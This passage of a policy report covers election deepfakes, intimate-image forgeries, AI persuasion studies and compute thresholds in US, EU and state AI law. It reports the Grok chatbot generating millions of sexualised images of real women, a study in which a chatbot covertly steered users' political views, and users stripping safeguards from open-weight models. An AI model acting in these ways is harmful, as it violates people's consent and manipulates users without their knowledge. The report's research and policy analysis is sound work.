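A strict rule on hacking know-how would slow the one part of this process that works well. The developers of widely used software often live in several countries, and under the 2015 American draft, a researcher in the United States could have needed a licence to send them a working demonstration of a flaw. The 2017 exemption for vulnerability disclosure removed that obstacle.

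The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on the day AISI published it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice to organisations as installing fixes within hours and connecting fewer systems to the internet. Few organisations can reliably install fixes that fast. Connecting fewer systems helps even those that cannot, because an attacker on the internet cannot directly reach an unconnected system, however quickly a model can write the attack.

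## Deepfakes and AI persuasion: what was feared and what happened

When AI reduces the work each attempt takes, hackers can try more targets, and the danger grows even if no single attack gets better. Before the 2024 elections, many people expected easily made fake video to increase the danger to voters in the same way. A *deepfake* is an image, recording or video in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something that never happened. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called false information the "most severe short-term risk the world faces" and said that AI was amplifying it. That month voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary.

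American states responded quickly. According to R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process*, 20 states had laws on AI-generated election falsehoods, 15 of them passed in 2024. Most required a label on deceptive content, while California, Minnesota and Texas banned it. Nearly all the laws protected candidates and campaigns but did not cover fakes about the voting process, such as a false announcement that a polling station had closed.

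Fortune (2024) described California's laws as among the toughest in the country. One, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove fakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Another, AB 2839, banned "materially deceptive" election content and let anyone who received it sue.

### Counting the fakes

After the elections, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the researchers behind the six-step framework, checked the prediction against WIRED magazine's list of political uses of AI in elections around the world. They published the results in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. For each case, they judged whether the maker meant to deceive and, if so, estimated the cost of making something similar with actors, voice impersonators or photo editors.

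Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied 78 cases of AI use in elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. A candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Of the 22 cases in which campaigns or their supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed intended only to improve the material.

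Without AI, each of the 39 deceptive fakes would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make, and at $500 each the whole set would have cost less than $20,000. Political operatives were already making fakes without AI. Somebody cut the word "not" out of a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory, and somebody else slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris to make her sound drunk. The News Literacy Project found that these "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-generated content among the false claims it recorded about the American election. In Bangladesh they were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

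### Demand and distribution

A false story affects an election only if somebody makes it, it reaches voters and they believe it. AI makes false stories easier to produce, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that production was never the bottleneck. People look for claims that fit what they already think and don't examine them closely, so a crude edit is good enough. People who disagree with a claim are hard to convince, however realistic the video is. Extra fakes therefore compete for the attention of the same partisans.

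Kapoor and Narayanan say this argument applies best to close, polarised races in which the main parties can reach voters about equally well. Where one side has little money or few skilled staff, cheap production might matter more. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* reaches a similar conclusion from a wider review of the 2024 evidence, and adds that changing many people's minds is hard by any method.

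*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a rival explanation. Influencers and political consultants mostly used AI in ways that were obvious or that promoted their own side, to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If that is right, the calm of 2024 depended partly on rules and public disapproval, and might not last without them. Both explanations predict few deceptive fakes, so the count can't show which is right.

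Counting incidents afterwards also captures only the fakes that somebody noticed and reported, so it tends to miss the most convincing ones and those that circulated in private messages. Each fake counts once, whether ten people or ten million saw it. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* accepts that the worst predictions did not come true, but says there is too little data to conclude that AI did not matter.

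The cost estimates are also for a single fake. Making a different one for each of 1,000 local groups would cost a campaign $300,000 without AI, at $300 each, and very little with it. Few campaigns seem to have tried this in 2024, but that may change. In April 2026, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* described much heavier use of deepfakes.

### The election laws in court

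In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI version of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it, and on 17 September he signed the California bills. Kohls's lawyers say they sued within minutes (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Kohls v. Bonta*). Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 two weeks later and struck it down in August 2025.

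In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in protecting them. But the American constitution allows a law to restrict political speech because of its content only if no less restrictive measure would work. California's AB 2839 punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not flattering ones. It let people who had suffered no injury sue, and it applied when harm was only "reasonably likely". People whose reputations suffered from a fake could already sue for defamation, breach of privacy or copyright infringement.

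Mendez had in effect compared the statute with existing law. California had cited the Biden call as evidence for its law, but the Federal Communications Commission used existing rules on automated calls, which apply with or without AI, to fine the man responsible $6 million. Since the call was a fixed recording, an impersonator could have made it about as easily.

Mendez also suggested narrower laws that might survive. A state could ban false statements about when, where or how to vote, or let only harmed candidates sue. Most states had instead protected candidates and left out the voting process.

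Earlier in August 2025, Mendez had also struck down AB 2655, the law that imposed the duty on platforms (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). Section 230, a federal law that limits platforms' liability for what their users post, overrode it. California appealed, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026.

A case in Montana involved even simpler technology. A political committee sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns, which anyone with ordinary photo software could have done at any time in the past 30 years. Three candidates complained under the state's 2025 deepfake law, and the committee sued. In September 2026 a federal judge barred the state from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer, finding that the law was not narrow enough, according to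 AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

### Faces and voices of private people

Kapoor and Narayanan excluded sexual images from their argument. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues had already found that open-weight models considerably increased the risk from such images. Some of this harm already existed, though. People had long used Photoshop to make fake nudes, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

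Open-weight image models let people with no skill make such pictures of a particular person, because another user can adjust a model with photographs of that person and share it. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, where no company can refuse a request. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that nobody could recall the models already in circulation. They thought it more practical to act against models tailored to make the pictures and against the sites that spread them.

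The arguments about election fakes do not apply to fake nudes. A fake nude can do harm when only a few dozen classmates see it, and it can humiliate its subject even if nobody believes it is real. Before these tools, private people were protected mainly because few people with the necessary skill would bother to forge pictures of somebody unknown. Schools and the law relied on such forgeries being rare, and the tools made a qualitative change by ending that rarity.

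Closed models can cause the same harm if their owners allow it. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

Voice cloning shows the same difference between public and private people. Impersonators learn to imitate presidents, but not private people. Cloning software needs only a short recording of a voice, and many people have posted one online. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 per cent of the time. They recognised a voice as AI-generated about 60 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing.

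Families and companies had used a familiar voice or face as proof of identity. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. A fraudster needs to convince only one person for a few minutes, so better fakes can directly help a scam succeed. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside the four scams on WIRED's list partly for this reason.

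It is harder to measure how much fraud voice cloning has added. Criminals were already phoning grandparents and pretending to be a grandchild in trouble, and victims often can't tell afterwards whether they heard a clone or a skilled impersonator over a poor connection. Hanging up and calling back on a known number is a simple defence, but it works only if people stop treating a familiar voice as proof of who is calling.

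### Rules about consent and publication

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery" made with AI or other software. Publishers of images of adults face up to two years in prison, and the maximum is higher for images of children. Websites and apps that host users' posts must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, so the duty was not yet in force during the wave of Grok images.

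The Act avoids several faults that sank California's election law. It protects an identifiable person who did not consent, and that person, rather than any viewer, requests the removal. It applies whether the picture helps or hurts a political cause. Congress also targeted distribution, the step that Kapoor and colleagues thought defenders could still control.

The Act also has gaps, since it covers publishing an image but not making one. It covers a forgery only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture, so it probably excludes obvious fakes, which can still humiliate people. Digital rights groups, including EFF, objected that the 48-hour deadline gives platforms little time to check a request, so platforms may remove lawful material to be safe.

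Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, generally prefer rules about uses and consequences to rules about the technology itself. They would accept a technology rule only where other rules are impractical, the harm is serious and traceable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Intimate deepfakes are one of their candidates for such a rule, because people can make them instantly, cheaply and in bulk. The rule might require image generators to block sexual images of real people. Such filters have not fully worked so far, and users can remove them from open-weight models. But a filter on a popular service would still stop people who want a picture in seconds and would not bother to install a model themselves.

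In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission decided that a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial" voice also covers AI voice clones. The decision helps against mass calls like the one in New Hampshire, but it adds little against a fraudster who phones one family, because that fraud was already illegal.

### AI as a persuader

Unlike deepfakes, which imitate evidence, chatbots can argue with voters. Canvassers and campaign volunteers do this well, but each can hold only one conversation at a time, so campaigns could never talk at length with most voters. If a chatbot can argue as well as a good canvasser, it removes that limit.

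*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people as persuaders in live text chats. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them, who included four world champions, had paid time to research the topics.

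| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion, against the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but this coaching made no statistically significant difference to their results.

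AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost at once. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made in a chat from about 37 to about 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted how far opinion moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were poor at noticing false claims.

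In a further test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

These experiments tested people who had agreed to a long written conversation, so they do not show that a chatbot would persuade people better than a friend or a canvasser at the door would. The researchers also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text, which a real campaign could allow. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

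### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Another worry is that a company could secretly instruct its chatbot to influence users who never asked about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to test this. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other users had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of these users had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

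The hidden campaign shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. The uncertainty range for the hidden campaign's effect, about −1.6 to 3.7 points, includes zero, although a more sensitive three-question measure showed a slight effect.

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the targeted users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity was not the whole explanation, because people who saw the argument more often were no more persuaded. A passing remark may be much weaker than a full discussion. The hidden messages contained about 54 words on the subject per conversation, against 212 in the open chat. Targeted users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less keen to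 keep using it.

Timing explains part of the gap between 1 and 21 points. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, when such effects are largest, and the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found suggests that much of the 21 points would have disappeared within months. Many users, by contrast, had last seen the hidden argument days or weeks before the final survey. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening for it within the previous 24 hours, the hidden campaign's effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still under a third of the open conversation's.

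A campaign with a smaller effect on each person can also move the electorate more if it reaches more people. If a campaign offers voters an open debate with a chatbot and one in a hundred accepts, a shift of 21 points among them moves the whole electorate by 0.21 points. A hidden campaign that shifts everyone who uses a popular assistant by 1 point would have a larger total effect if more than 21 per cent of the electorate used that assistant. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect this small could matter in a close election.

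Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers chose a subject on which few people have firm views, and they paid participants to use the chatbot. Other features made it harder. Participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers told the chatbot to be subtle. They also changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade.

The evidence so far suggests that persuasion no longer depends on the supply of skilled people with time to talk, because AI can do the talking, but that voters' attention still limits its effect. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. If people start to ask chatbots for political advice routinely, attention will become less of a limit.

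Laws written for deepfakes would not help against chatbots, which can mislead people in plain text without imitating anybody. California's AB 2839, for example, covered only audio and visual media. Labels may not help much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling readers that a message came from AI did not make it less persuasive.

Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders audit chatbots by repeatedly sending them the same questions and watching for changes in the answers. But the chatbot in their own experiment argued against whatever each user already believed, so an auditor using a new account with no history might see nothing unusual. Auditors would need accounts that express different political views and have weeks of ordinary conversation in their history.

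## Compute thresholds for frontier AI models

The same chatbot can argue with a voter, coach a novice biologist or break into a company's network. Developers build general-purpose models and customers decide most of the uses, so a rule about one use doesn't cover the others. Lawmakers who wanted to act before a model reached the public needed to decide which models to regulate based on some feature of the model itself. Most chose *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A *compute threshold* is the amount of training compute above which legal duties begin.

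### Counting operations

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in its training text, then adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its mistakes. Engineers count the multiplications and additions this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a conventional model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

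A regulator who does not know a model's design can estimate its training compute from the hardware. If a company runs 30,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they complete 10²⁶ operations in about 96 days. At $2 an hour for each chip, the run costs about $140 million. A run of 10²⁵ operations on the same chips takes under ten days and costs about $14 million.

A compute threshold had several advantages. For more than a decade, models trained with more compute had usually turned out more capable. Developers have to book chips before training begins, so they know in advance whether a rule will apply, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists. Only a handful of companies could pay for the largest runs, so a high threshold would exempt universities and small firms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large runs, unlike training data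 and algorithms, use enough electricity for outsiders to detect and depend on advanced chips that governments can withhold.

Training compute is harder to check in practice than in theory. Ansari notes that the American, European and British arrangements all relied on developers' own reports. Cloud companies already record chip use for billing, and software has recognised AI training from such records with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

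In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt the largest training runs. They give a different reason for using compute, which is that tests of a model find only the dangers somebody has thought to test for, while a compute threshold can be applied without listing the dangers first. The best argument for regulating crops by breeding method was much the same.

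### Rules in Washington, Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

President Biden set the first compute threshold for frontier AI models in an executive order of October 2023. Developers had to tell the government about any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, because these models are much smaller and officials feared people would use them to design pathogens. The order also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. No publicly known model had passed 10²⁶ when Biden signed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a few weeks before xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

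The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses two compute thresholds. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft guidelines had suggested 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick. Developers of general-purpose models must meet basic duties, such as having a copyright policy.

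The Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations matches the most advanced ones and therefore carries "systemic risk", which its developer must assess and reduce. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or expecting to cross it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer can contest the presumption. The Commission can designate a model below the line as carrying systemic risk, and it can move the line through a delegated act, which needs no new vote on the law. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can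 now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

In September 2024 California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, partly because a smaller model might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice and a year later signed SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It covers anyone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose model. These developers must publish basic facts about the model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

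California's statute defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evaded control. The definition leaves out information that people can get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model). A company therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one, and the law avoids the mistake of using last year's products as the baseline. But only companies covered by the count of operations must make this comparison.

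New York's legislature first passed a broader law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered *distilled* models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, if they cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definitions almost word for word. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the provisions removed, including the cost test, the coverage of distilled models and a ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When the amended law passed in March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to override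 state AI laws altogether.

| Rule | Operations | Other tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological sequence models | A separate line for computing clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Developers can contest the presumption, and officials can add models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | More duties above $500 million of revenue | In force since January 2026 |
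| New York RAISE Act, first version | 10²⁶ | $100 million of compute, or $5 million for distilled models | Replaced in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | 10²⁶ | More duties above $500 million of revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### What a first filter can and cannot do

Two papers from 2024 shaped the debate over these rules. In one, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute as a first filter. They argued that it identifies early and easily which models deserve a closer look, and that regulators then need other evidence, such as tests of the finished model, to decide what its developer must do.

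The AI researcher Sara Hooker replied that governments were adopting thresholds without good evidence that compute predicts risk. The relationship changes too fast for a fixed number to capture. Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, did worse on standard tests than Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion. Hooker also pointed out that developers can greatly improve a model after training, for instance by letting it use other software. If governments must have thresholds, Hooker wanted them to change as the field does and to form part of a wider index of risk.

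The two positions are closer than they look, since Heim and Koessler never claimed that compute measures danger. They differ on how much it matters when a compute threshold misses a dangerous model. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and closer review can then clear the model, but a dangerous model below the threshold never gets that review.

The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold and an independent scientific panel can alert it to risky ones. But in February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had put off working on the criteria for designating models. The California and New York laws contain no power to add a model that falls below 10²⁶ operations. California's legislators acknowledged in the statute's preamble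 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### The same ability for a ninth of the compute

Better algorithms and training data keep reducing the number of operations needed to get the same result. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to bring a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is close to a threefold improvement each year.

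If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer can match it with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations next year and about 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. About a month later, the compute needed also falls below the European threshold. The middle row of the table shows this case, and the other two rows use the ends of Epoch AI's range.

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after one year | After two years | After three years | Time until a match needs under 10²⁵ |
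|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Nearly 4 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 5.3 times | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²³ | 17 months |

Epoch AI measured how well models predict text and left out improvements made in the later stages of training, so the compute needed for a given level of useful ability has probably fallen faster than the middle row suggests. Key length became outdated as an export test in a similar way, though mainly because hardware got cheaper. Cheaper hardware also affects compute thresholds, because more companies can afford a run of 10²⁶ operations.

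Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has been doubling about every six months, or quadrupling every year, according to Ansari. A fixed threshold therefore becomes too high for one aim and too low for another. Lawmakers who want to cover every model as capable as the ones that first worried them would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ to a ninth of that, 1.1 × 10²⁵, within two years. Lawmakers who want to cover only the leading developers would have to raise it sixteenfold over the same period, to 1.6 × 10²⁷, which is 144 times the lower threshold.

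European governments have mostly asked for a higher threshold. GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass 10²⁵, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The next month, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Ansari describes a proposal to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly.

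*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September 2026.

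A higher fixed threshold would not stay selective for long. In 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations of training compute by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They also forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would capture about 14 to 16 models each year through 2028.

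Raising the compute threshold fits the AI Act, which defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. It fits less well with the fear that AI will help people make weapons, because a model that can guide someone through a dangerous procedure is no safer when better models exist. Its marginal risk does shrink once many people can download an equally capable model. But if the other capable models are closed and their owners block dangerous requests, a new model that answers them could add a lot of risk even if it is far less capable than the leading models.

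Al Ramiah and colleagues propose running a broad set of tests on new models and lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with fewer operations than the previous best. That would keep compute as the trigger while using capability to set its level. They concede that tests are still too imprecise to do this without a large safety margin.

### Capability that the count misses

Three developments since 2024 have weakened the link between training compute and capability further.

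The first is *reinforcement learning*, in which a developer gives a trained model problems with checkable answers and strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Both American states count the operations used in this step, and Cooley warns that they could push a model over the threshold even if its original training did not. If a company spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

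Reinforcement learning has at times added a great deal of ability with few additional operations. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its model V3, and that turning V3 into R1 through reinforcement learning added about a fifth to that total. In January 2025 R1 came close to OpenAI's best released model on several tests of mathematics and programming, though its total was less than half the European threshold. Developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning, which is included in the count, but total compute still doesn't consistently track ability. GPT-5, released in August 2025, clearly outperformed GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, yet Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less compute to train.

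The second development is computation at the time of use, which engineers call *inference*. A model can write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, or attempt a problem many times. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of writing a working attack on a piece of software, and its user can easily check whether an attempt works. Twenty independent attempts produce at least one success about 88 per cent of the time, with no change in the model's training compute.

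*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European, American and British thresholds all leave out the computation used at inference. It suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ in one that works on the problem for longer. These figures are illustrative, and the reduction surely differs between tasks. Repeated attempts help most where success is easy to recognise, as in hacking or mathematics, and much less in biology, where checking a plan takes weeks in a laboratory.

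Regulators could attach duties to inference instead. Ansari rates 20 ways of doing this, such as monitoring what customers ask for, and finds that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. These measures work best when the company that runs the model cooperates. None is adequate against a capable state that runs a model itself, and a person who downloads an open-weight model can remove any safeguards built into it.

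The third development is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Learning from the stronger model's answers takes the smaller model far fewer operations than finding them itself. DeepSeek released R1 along with small models that it had trained on R1's answers, and these small models did much better on mathematics than their size would suggest.

Rules differ on how to count the compute behind artificial training data and distilled models. European developers must include the compute they use to generate artificial training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, and a distilled version of a large model inherits the original's total. This works when one company makes both models, but a company that trains on a competitor's answers can't know how many operations the competitor used. The first version of New York's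 law avoided this problem by basing coverage only on whether the larger model was covered and whether the smaller one cost more than $5 million. After the amendment, neither state's law mentions distillation, so probably only the operations used to train the distilled model itself count toward its total.

A similar gap exists for modified models. Cooley advises companies that modify a covered model to check whether New York's law applies to them. The law's definition of a developer suggests that it usually will not, because a developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power. Someone who downloads an open-weight model trained with 10²⁶ operations and uses a thousandth as many to remove its safeguards would fall far below that amount.

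### Ordinary computers and compliant chips

American export officials had faced both of these problems, an outdated threshold and a loophole, in their controls on hardware. In the 1990s they limited computer exports by theoretical speed, measured in millions of operations a second. From 1996, civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, India and Russia could buy machines rated up to 7,000 without a licence. Ordinary machines soon reached such speeds, and in 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 as the first personal computer that the American government had classified as a weapon.

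The White House raised the limit to 12,300 that year and, after several more increases, to 190,000 in 2002. Congress had slowed the process in 1997 by requiring a 180-day wait before an increase could take effect. The limit also applied only to single machines, and buyers learned to link many cheap ones together. By then it was little help in identifying which exports mattered for weapons design.

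The chip controls failed faster. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reduced the data speed of its best products and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the government replaced the data-speed limit with one on performance per unit of chip area, and the new rules restricted both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits.

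Burk's phrase "perverse innovation" describes this well. An AI developer could likewise stop training just short of 10²⁶ operations. It would give up more than Nvidia did, because the operation count covers most of what goes into training, while data speed was only one feature of a chip. But heavier use of inference or distillation could recover much of the lost ability.

The comparison also shows why the power to amend a threshold matters. American officials could rewrite the chip rules within a year of seeing the new products. The European Commission has a comparable power but has not used it. California's legislators did not delegate the power to amend their threshold, so changing it requires a new statute.

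### Company size, use, or several signs at once

Some researchers would regulate companies rather than models. In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a trigger based on a company's annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as a possible figure. A company cannot escape this trigger by training more efficiently. It also suits duties that aren't tied to a particular model, such as protecting trained parameters from theft.

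Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, similarly argue for independent audits of whole companies. They argue that a model can cause harm even if a company only uses it internally, and that testing models one at a time misses how staff and management handle risk. They define a frontier model as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, rather than by the compute used to train it. This definition updates automatically as the best models improve, but someone has to test models to apply it.

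Ordinary measures of company size work badly for deciding which AI developers to regulate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom commissioned, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI looked small by headcount, and that DeepSeek showed how influential a small developer could be. A headcount rule might miss all of them and catch a large manufacturer that was only trying out AI.

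California's $500 million revenue test applies only to companies that have already trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it doesn't cover large companies that build no frontier models. But a company with billions from investors and nothing yet on sale could train the most capable model in the world and face only the lighter duties. A test based on spending would cover that company, though it might miss one that trains models very efficiently.

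Another option is to regulate what people do with a model instead of the model itself. Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models have no shared purpose, so rules at that level can attach only to technical features and end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". An AI system that screens job applicants should comply with employment law whether training it took 10²² operations or 10²⁷. They also worry that compute thresholds could catch harmless work such as climate modelling, which was a fair objection to the 2023 order's purely numerical thresholds. The state laws avoid this problem by covering only models that have broad training data and many uses.

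Rules about use work less well against the dangers that led to compute thresholds. Using a model to make a pathogen is already a crime. Such crimes have been rare because few people have the skill, and the fear is that models will supply it. Wang and colleagues accept that waiting for harm may be inadequate when the harm is catastrophic, and they cite nuclear safety as a case where regulators are right to control the technology itself. Under their conditions, a technical trigger could be justified if the danger is plausible.

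The remaining option is to combine several signs. Bommasani and colleagues give the clearest account of how to choose among them, asking when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. An earlier New York rule on AI shows why verification matters. It let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and most published nothing.

| What triggers the rule | Similar rule elsewhere | When the figure is known | Main weakness for AI |
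|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the company | Firms with 10 or fewer staff need not keep some injury records | Before training | Misses small, capable developers |
| Training compute or cost | Factories need permits above a set tonnage of pollution | Before training | Says little about risk, and ages quickly |
| Results of tests on the model | A limit on lead in children's products | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
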